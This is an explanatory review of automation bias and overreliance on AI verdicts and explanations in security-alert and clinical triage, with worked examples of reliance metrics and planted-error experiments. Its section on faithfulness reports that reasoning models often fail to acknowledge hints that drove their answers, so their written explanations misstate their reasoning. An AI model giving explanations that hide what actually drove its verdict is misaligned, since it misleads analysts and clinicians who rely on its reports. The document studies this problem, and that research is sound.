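# Automation bias and overreliance on AI explanations in high-stakes triage

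## Triage, evidence and automation bias

Triage is the quick sorting of incoming cases to decide which need handling, how soon and by whom. Emergency departments triage patients, and security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and investigate alerts, triage signs of intrusion. The person doing triage can escalate a case for more work or close it, which ends work on it. AI systems now give these people a verdict on a case and a written explanation, meaning the reasons the system states for the verdict.

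Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and to discount contrary information or fail to look for it. Psychologists studying cockpits described it in the 1990s, long before automated aids came with written explanations. In triage, it does the most damage when a wrong verdict leads someone to close a real case, because nobody investigates the case after that.

### One alert and one patient

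Suppose a SOC analyst opens an alert at two in the morning about a laptop in the finance department. The laptop ran an encoded command in PowerShell, Windows' built-in scripting tool, and then connected to an outside server. The alert includes an AI verdict of "benign" at 93% confidence and a three-sentence explanation: the command matches the company's software-deployment tool, the laptop belongs to a group due for an update this week, and the server belongs to a large content-delivery network. The raw logs appear below the explanation.

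The analyst can check nearly all of this. The process log will show whether the deployment tool started the command, and the update calendar will show whether the laptop was listed. If the other laptops in the group ran the same command that night, the benign explanation becomes much stronger. But each check takes minutes, and there may be sixty more alerts in the queue. The time and effort it takes to check an AI output against the evidence is its verification cost.

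The analyst then has to close or escalate the alert, which requires several judgments. One is how likely an intrusion is. The 93% bears only on this judgment. It is the system's confidence, its stated probability that the verdict is correct, and its usefulness depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the system is well calibrated, about 93 in 100 verdicts with that number are correct. Another judgment is severity, or how much harm would follow if the suspected problem were real. Losing a laptop that can approve payments is worse than losing one that runs the lobby display. A third concerns authority, the right to take or approve a given action, which a named role holds. The analyst may be free to close the alert but have no right to cut the finance director off the network. Finally, the analyst stops gathering evidence at some point, and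 the condition for doing so is a stopping rule, even if it is unwritten.

Triage in an emergency department has the same structure. A nurse sees a 58-year-old with nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw. Software suggests a low-urgency category and gives a heavy meal, a normal pulse and the absence of chest pain as reasons. The nurse can ask more questions, repeat the blood pressure or record an electrocardiogram (ECG), and then chooses between the waiting room and a bed, since discharge is usually a physician's decision. Unlike an intruder, who has reason to make the logs look ordinary, the patient can answer questions and has no wish to mislead anyone.

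A nurse can't tell much about how good a system is from the hospital's decision to install it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an outside test of a sepsis model already in clinical use. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of ranking a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

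### Names for the errors

An analyst who closes the laptop alert because of a wrong "benign" verdict has made a commission error, which means following automated advice that is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when the detection software raises no alert about the laptop and nobody reads its logs. The two are easy to confuse in a SOC because both leave an intrusion uninvestigated, but the analyst is shown wrong advice only in a commission error.

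Overreliance is accepting AI advice that one should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice that one should have accepted. Both terms describe what someone did in a particular case, while automation bias is a tendency across cases. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, an analyst can distrust a tool and still accept its verdict because the shift ends in ten minutes.

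Underreliance gets less attention, but it can also be harmful. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Some of the gap between the model alone and the physicians using it probably comes from physicians disregarding good answers, though poor prompting could also explain it.

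Complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, usually by someone who assumes it is working. People can easily use the word to assign blame. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation for a missed problem when the real cause lies in how people decide under uncertainty, and that how someone uses a computer aid depends on the details of the case, the person's skill and the aid's design. A SOC manager who blames a missed intrusion on laziness will probably not examine the screen the analyst was using.

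### From the cockpit to the clinic

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, spent much of the 1990s studying whether aids that prevent some human errors also create new ones. With Burdick, they published their best-known experiment as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

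Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the monitor could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the monitor missed six and gave a wrong directive on six more.

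Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though gauges they knew to be right contradicted them, and only one student followed none. That figure has no comparison group because the students without the monitor received no directives.

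The monitor still helped on the whole. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, and unaided students to 83.68. The monitor itself was right on 88, so students who had both the monitor and a set of perfect instruments performed about as well as the monitor alone. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that its directives were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. This is evidence against the view that overreliance is simply too much trust. Responsibility was a better predictor, since students who felt more strongly that the monitor had taken over the job of watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

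These participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and they could check the monitor at a glance. A SOC analyst has more training but needs much more effort to verify an alert, and it isn't obvious which difference matters more. The evidence on professionals from the same period is limited, and one result is reported inconsistently. Goddard, whose doctoral thesis contains a systematic review published in a journal in 2012, reports that a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues found 55% omission errors and no commission errors. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a 2010 review, describe what looks like the same experiment but put commission errors at 100%. In their account, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots had insisted in interviews that they would only reduce the engine to idle. The student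 data are safer to rely on until someone reconciles the two accounts.

Skitka's group suggested two reasons why people might follow a directive that their own instruments contradict. They may stop looking once the advice arrives, or they may see the contradiction and discount it. Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of misplaced attention. An operator with several tasks gives too little attention to the automated one, or an operator making a decision gives too much to the aid's output and too little to everything else. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and training do not easily remove them. If they are right, showing the logs on the same screen as the verdict does not guarantee that an operator will read them or give them enough weight.

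Goddard reviewed 74 studies of people working with automated decision support, selected from 13,821 records, and pooled four healthcare studies that compared clinicians who received wrong computer advice with clinicians who received none. Three were about ECG reading and one was about nurses checking medication orders. Clinicians made the error the advice pointed to in 54% of decisions when they received the advice and in 42% when they did not. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

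The 42% matters as much as the 26% increase, because many people who agree with bad advice would have made the same mistake on their own. Counting every agreement with wrong advice therefore exaggerates the bias. Goddard prefers to count "negative consultations", in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and switches to a wrong one. In four studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, clinicians went from 29% correct to 50% after using the system, but abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases. The four studies had no control group, and Goddard describes the pooled estimate as small and indicative.

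In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that automation bias persists with general-purpose AI and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Annotation is very different from intrusion detection, but the effect of effort is what we would expect if the effort of checking drives overreliance. In medicine, Sánchez finds that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or design-limited studies, which leave open how large or lasting the effects are.

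### What an explanation is worth as evidence

The monitor in Skitka's simulator displayed only a directive, while the laptop alert gives the analyst a directive and an argument for it. The argument is a further reason to believe the verdict only if it is evidence for that verdict, though it is tempting to count it anyway. An observation is evidence if it is more probable under one account of the case than under another, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more probable it is.

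likelihood ratio = P(observation if malicious) ÷ P(observation if benign)

To update a belief, the analyst multiplies the odds that the alert is malicious by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however persuasive the observation felt.

In an invented example for the laptop, 2% of alerts like this one are malicious, which is odds of 2 to 98. The system returns "benign" for 95% of harmless alerts and, mistakenly, for 30% of malicious ones, so a "benign" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32. Multiplying the odds by this ratio lowers the probability of an attack from 2% to about 0.6%. The verdict is therefore fairly useful evidence.

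Whenever this system returns "benign", it also produces a fluent explanation about deployment tools and update schedules, which reads just as well when the verdict is wrong. Given the verdict, the explanation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability should stay at 0.6%, and an analyst who feels surer after reading the explanation has counted the verdict twice.

Then the analyst opens the process log and finds that an email attachment, not the deployment tool, started the command. If that happens in 60% of malicious cases and 2% of benign ones, the likelihood ratio is 30, and the probability that the alert is malicious rises from 0.6% to about 16%. (The multiplication assumes that the process log did not already factor into the verdict.) The alert is still more likely harmless than not, but few SOCs would want to close it when there is a one-in-six chance of an intruder in the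 finance department.

An explanation can be informative, with a likelihood ratio different from 1. If the system's reasons tend to be vague or inconsistent when its verdicts are wrong, their quality is evidence about the verdict, though someone would have to measure how strong that evidence is. More often, an explanation is useful because it makes a specific claim that the analyst can check. For example, the claim "The laptop is due for an update this week" changes the odds very little before the analyst checks the calendar, but could change them a lot afterward.

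### Lists of features and paragraphs of prose

Older security classifiers output only a score, and the usual explanation highlights features of the input. For the laptop, it might list the encoded command and the unusual hour as raising the score and the familiar server as lowering it, with a weight for each. The list makes no argument, but each item refers to something in the logs, although the weights usually only approximate how the classifier behaves, and the classifier may be wrong about unusual hours.

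A language model writes prose that joins facts into a story and can add a claim that appears in none of the logs. The prose is also fluent, so it is easy to follow whether or not it is true. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users may mistake stylistic polish for reliability, since current models tend to state errors as confidently as everything else.

The reasons given in the prose may also not be the ones that produced the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). Most tests of faithfulness concern chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) says that whatever in the prompt affects the answer should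 do so through the written reasoning. In an unfaithful case, something in the prompt affects the answer without passing through that reasoning.

Researchers usually test for shortcuts by adding a misleading hint to a question, seeing whether the model's answer changes, and then checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time, according to the survey of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The rate may differ for models from late 2026. In a SOC, the hint might be an old note on the laptop's record that reads "noisy machine, usually nothing". The note could lead the model to a benign verdict while its explanation discusses only deployment tools, so an analyst could check every sentence of the explanation without learning about the note.

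*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites more encouraging work from 2025, in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Together, these findings suggest that explanations may be least faithful on easy, routine cases, which make up most of a triage queue, though none of the studies in this group tested security alerts. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which internal reasoning traces appeared more faithful than visible outputs, so the short explanation on an analyst's screen may also be a worse guide than the reasoning behind it.

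An explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning does not determine whether it is true. A model may accurately describe the faulty inference that led it to clear a compromised laptop. It may also cite a deployment tool that played no part in its verdict, and still direct the analyst to the one log entry that settles the case.

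## How reliance on AI advice is measured

When an analyst closes a laptop alert that the AI wrongly called "benign", the ticket doesn't show whether the analyst had been about to escalate it or already thought it harmless. Researchers therefore need to know what the analyst thought before seeing the advice to count Goddard's "negative consultations", in which advice changes a correct decision to an incorrect one.

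### Judging before and after the advice

Psychologists use a design called the judge-advisor system to study how people take advice from each other. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this design or a longer version of it.

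On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an alert is malicious, a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) counts only the four in which the first answer and the advice differ.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Label if nobody recorded the first answer | Label used by Schemmer and colleagues |
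|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
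| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |

When a study records only final answers, researchers count people who would have been wrong anyway as overreliant, and count people who already agreed with correct advice as relying on it well. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because an observer can't tell whether someone who gives the same answer throughout relied on the AI or on themselves.

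### Formulas for following advice

Suppose an analyst judges 200 alerts under this design. Initially, the analyst and the AI are both right on 140 alerts, only the AI is right on 40, and only the analyst is right on 20. For simplicity, they are never both wrong. Alone, the analyst would get 80% right and the AI 90%. After seeing the advice, the analyst switches to the AI's answer on 30 of the 40 alerts where only the AI was right, and keeps the original answer on 8 of the 20 where the AI was wrong.

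agreement rate = final answers that match the AI ÷ all decisions = 182 ÷ 200 = 0.91

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement = 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70

Neither formula accounts for whether the advice was right. The agreement rate is high mainly because the analyst and the AI initially agreed on 140 alerts.

When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved from their initial estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two estimates.

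weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst puts the chance of an intrusion at 60%, the AI puts it at 10% and the analyst settles on 35%, the weight of advice is (35 − 60) ÷ (10 − 60), or 0.5. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis inverts this fraction.) A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people move about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and that general practitioners estimating cancer risk moved about 54% of the way toward an algorithm. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It can also fall below 0 or above 1, and researchers often trim such values to fit the range, which can hide how strongly some people reacted.

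To find out whether someone relied on the AI at the right times, Schemmer and colleagues use two ratios.

relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases first wrong where the AI was right = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75

relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ cases first right where the AI was wrong = 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40

These ratios are easy to misread separately. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random in 70% of disagreements will score about 0.70 on AI reliance and 0.30 on self-reliance. The two scores add up to about 1 for anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is right, so only a sum above 1 is a sign that a person can tell good advice from bad. The analyst's sum is 1.15, not much better than chance.

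The same check suggests a different interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict scored 0.30 on AI reliance and 0.72 on self-reliance, and the researchers took the 0.72 to mean that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well. But these participants switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where they should have and 28% of those where they shouldn't have, so they seem mostly to have kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI switched in 39% and 31% of these cases respectively, so they were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong.

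A combined score can hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so most of the gain must have come from accepting more of the right advice. The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases produced more correct switches than highlighted features did, but fewer correct refusals than no explanation.

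Questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Most of these measurements also come from people with no stake in the task. Lay participants or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The tasks ranged from hotel reviews and bird identification to loans and medical diagnosis, but none involved security alerts.

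### Twenty-eight experts and a 25% line

Rosbach and colleagues tested 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, a task they do as part of their job. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again, this time with an AI estimate. In both rounds, they did half the images against a ten-second countdown.

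The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To count cases of automation bias, the researchers had to classify percentage estimates as right or wrong. Direct DNA sequencing requires 25% tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. The 28 experts made 560 judgments with the AI. In 67 of these, the expert had moved to the AI's side of 25% since the first round, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper's automation bias rate of 7% is 38 divided by 560.

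The 7% is a share of all judgments made with the AI, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so this error couldn't occur. Experts who start with the right answer and get wrong advice must therefore give up their answer more than 7% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were, so the exact rate can't be calculated. The same 38 errors make up 57% of the 67 crossings. By this measure, switching to the AI's side did more harm than good, even though the average error fell.

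Rosbach and colleagues compare their 7% with the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review, but the long gap between rounds makes their figure hard to interpret. The gap made experts less likely to remember their first answers, but it also meant that they judged the image afresh instead of revising their first estimate. Someone who estimates 23% one day might well estimate 27% two weeks later without any AI. No group repeated the task unaided, so nobody knows how many of the 67 crossings were due to ordinary inconsistency.

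Time pressure did not change the number of these errors, which was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown, but it raised their average size from 19.4 percentage points to 27.8. The researchers' explanation is that experts relied more on the AI when they were in a hurry. The average weight of advice, measured with a version that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

Greater reliance on the AI could make errors larger without making them more frequent. In an invented case, the true figure is 15%, the expert first estimates 20% and the AI estimates 60%. If the expert gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48, the final estimate is about 39%; with a weight of 0.54, it is about 42%. Both are over the 25% line, so each counts as one error, but the second is further from the truth. That difference is less than 3 points, whereas the experiment found one of more than 8.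 The experiment had only 19 errors in each condition, and their size varied widely, so chance could account for much of the difference it found. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance is firmer than the evidence that it made the resulting errors worse.

### When it is right to follow every error

Measuring overreliance by counting the wrong advice that people followed can penalise the best available policy. If the analyst with 200 alerts had accepted every AI verdict, 180 final answers would have been right, but the analyst would have followed all 20 of the AI's errors and scored 0 on self-reliance. Instead, the analyst refused 8 wrong verdicts and 10 correct ones, and got 178 right. With the same 10 mistaken refusals, the analyst would have had to catch at least 11 of the AI's 20 errors to do better than accepting every verdict.

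Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. They imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so relying on the AI was "appropriate" for one and "inappropriate" for the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. They propose judging the strategy instead, and calling reliance appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly in deferring to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

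Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this. They write that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always follow whichever performs better on average, the person or the AI. They designed their ratios for tasks where at least some errors have a pattern that a person could spot.

The case for deferring to the AI rests on assumptions that may not hold in a SOC. One is that all mistakes are equally harmful, but closing an alert for a real intrusion is usually much worse than escalating a harmless update. Another is that the AI will be as accurate on the next alert as it was on past ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to look for activity it gets wrong. An analyst who always defers also can't be more accurate than the AI, even when the analyst knows something the AI doesn't.

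### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to measure how much of this waste comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much comes from following it on the wrong cases. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, must choose between the person's first answer and the AI's, and always picks the one more likely to pay off. If every right answer is worth the same and the logs always reveal who is right, the analyst's 200 alerts give these scores:

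| Score | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the AI and never following it | 90% |
| Benchmark | The ideal decision-maker's score | 100% |
| Benchmark at the analyst's switch rate | The ideal decision-maker's score with exactly 42 switches (the 40 needed, plus 2 mistakes) | 99% |
| Actual performance | The analyst's final answers | 89% |

Combining the analyst with the AI could add at most 10 percentage points here, the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. The framework expresses each kind of loss as a share of this gap.

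reliance loss = (100 − 99) ÷ 10 = 0.1

discrimination loss = (99 − 89) ÷ 10 = 1.0

The analyst switched to the AI's verdict in 70% of disagreements, while the ideal rate was 67%. That is overreliance by Guo and colleagues' definition, but nearly all the loss comes from switching on the wrong alerts, not from switching too often. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore do little good, and the analyst instead needs a better way to tell which verdicts are wrong.

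If the logs contain nothing that distinguishes the AI's errors from its correct verdicts, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI every time, and the analyst who switched to the AI's verdict in 70% of disagreements relied on it too little. Whether someone overrelies on the AI therefore depends on what they could have learned from the evidence, which researchers have to estimate. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by assuming the right choice in every case could be known, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

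They then reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led participants to overrely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance much less than accepting its answers on the wrong questions. In an experiment on hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. A study with such a large gap can't show whether people and AI complement each other.

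In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, as in the judge-advisor design. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer takes extra time and appears to change the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure. In a SOC where the AI's verdict is on the screen when the alert opens, reliance may be worse than experiments with this design suggest.

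### Cases whose answer nobody learns

Both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, and all of Guo and colleagues' scores, require someone to know the right answer. Experimenters arrange this in advance. Researchers had paid people to write the fake hotel reviews, and at least one pathologist had checked the cell counts in the tissue images. A SOC usually learns the right answer only for the alerts it investigates.

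The missing answers make both the analyst and the AI look better than they are. Suppose all 20 of the AI's errors were "benign" verdicts on real intrusions. The analyst rejected 8 of them and escalated the alerts, and investigators confirmed the intrusions. The analyst accepted the other 12 and closed the alerts. The SOC now knows of only 8 wrong verdicts, all of which the analyst caught, so self-reliance appears to be 1.0 when it is 0.40. If the SOC counts closed alerts as harmless, the AI also appears to be right 96% of the time instead of 90%.

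A manager can still measure agreement rates, switch rates and the weight of advice without knowing the correct answers, but can't tell from them whether an analyst is following good or bad advice. Fok and Weld's proposal helps a little, because it doesn't require the outcome of the alert at hand. It does require a reasonable estimate of how accurate the AI and the analyst are, which has to come from alerts with known answers.

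Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect on questions with no agreed answer, such as ethical judgments. A closed alert, by contrast, has an answer that someone could often find by investigating. Emergency departments have a similar problem with patients who go home and never return, because those patients may have recovered or gone to another hospital.

A SOC can get an unbiased estimate by fully investigating a random sample of closed alerts, but few of them will be real intrusions. In the earlier example, 0.6% of alerts with a "benign" verdict were malicious, and at that rate a sample of 500 would contain about three. Planting test alerts with known answers takes less work, but it measures reliance only for the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant.

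## What people do when AI advice conflicts with the evidence

Researchers study how people respond to wrong AI advice by planting cases with known answers, in which people have the means to notice the error. A security operations center (SOC) can test its analysts the same way. Most of these experiments are in medicine, and in most of them people often followed the wrong advice. But child-welfare workers frequently overrode wrong risk scores in their real jobs, and radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

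### Planted errors in diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the usual medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers intended the errors to be ones a trained doctor could identify.

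Three other physicians, who didn't know which group had written which answer, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group given sound recommendations and 73.3% in the group given the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

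The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

However, both groups had AI. The control group's 84.9% includes whatever the correct recommendations contributed, so the trial measures the cost of getting wrong advice instead of right advice. The cost compared with no advice at all is probably smaller. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. (The same group has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians.)

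An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), has the same limitation but a more striking result. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

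RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, reports that when the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80% of cases and very experienced ones in 82%. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Sánchez describes the ten correct suggestions as a way to give the system credibility. A radiologist who has just agreed with all ten has good reason to expect the next one to be right. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a success rate from a short record, puts the chance at (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 92%. In the 40 cases that followed, the suggestions were right only 70% of the time, and the radiologists had no warning that the system had got worse. A new tool in a SOC could gain credibility in the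 same way during a few quiet weeks, when nearly every alert is harmless and "benign" is nearly always correct. But since every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the study can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the effect.

The radiologists also rejected correct advice. If their accuracy with correct suggestions held for the 28 in the second set, the inexperienced group got about 62% of that set's 40 cases right, and the very experienced group got about 71%. Accepting every suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones, would have given a score of 70%.

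### Sixty patients who contradict the label

A radiologist can misread a mammogram, so some of these errors may come from failing to see the evidence. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, used evidence that needed almost no interpretation. They used the survey platform Prolific to recruit people who twice confirmed that they worked as doctors, and kept 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

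Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups had the same chance of recovery. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

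| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
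| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians made the AI's labels look correct by acting on them. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" ones. At the programmed rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the labels were correct, even though the difference came entirely from which patients the physician chose to treat. SOC analysts can be misled in the same way if they mostly investigate the alerts that the AI labels malicious.

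The physicians could have avoided this by comparing only the patients they had treated, 70% of whom recovered in both groups. The average physician treated about 17 "low sensitivity" patients and saw about 12 recover, whereas only about 7 would have recovered if the label had meant that the drug would cure 40% of them.

likelihood ratio = (0.7 ÷ 0.4)¹² × (0.3 ÷ 0.6)⁵ ≈ 26

This result is about 26 times more probable if the label is meaningless than if it means a 40% cure rate, which is strong evidence by the standards of the laptop alert. It was harder to learn that the drug did nothing in the second experiment, because physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and they left only six or seven of the "high sensitivity" patients untreated. Their ratings for the "high sensitivity" group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians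 may have reported that recovery rate without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway.

It isn't clear that the AI had much to do with this, and the bias may be toward labels in general. In 2025, the same researchers ran the task with ordinary internet users, without presenting the classification as coming from an AI, and got the same pattern. In the first of the two experiments with physicians, neither the physicians' attitudes toward AI nor their views of this AI's reliability predicted how closely they followed it.

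Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the classification could have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and were trained to follow established protocols. That is a good reason to follow the classification for the first few patients but a weaker one after 60, and it doesn't explain why the physicians also rated the drug higher for one group than for the other.

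### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested the effect of the AI label directly. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers then gave their own mark.

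A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be 3 points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points when the mark came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from an algorithm, a difference of about 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%, which is the paper's headline figure.

In the lenient version, teachers were off by 1.93 points when shown a colleague's mark and 1.81 when shown an algorithm's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that people defer to an AI only when it is harsh. But the confidence interval for the lenient version runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so this part of the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh version.

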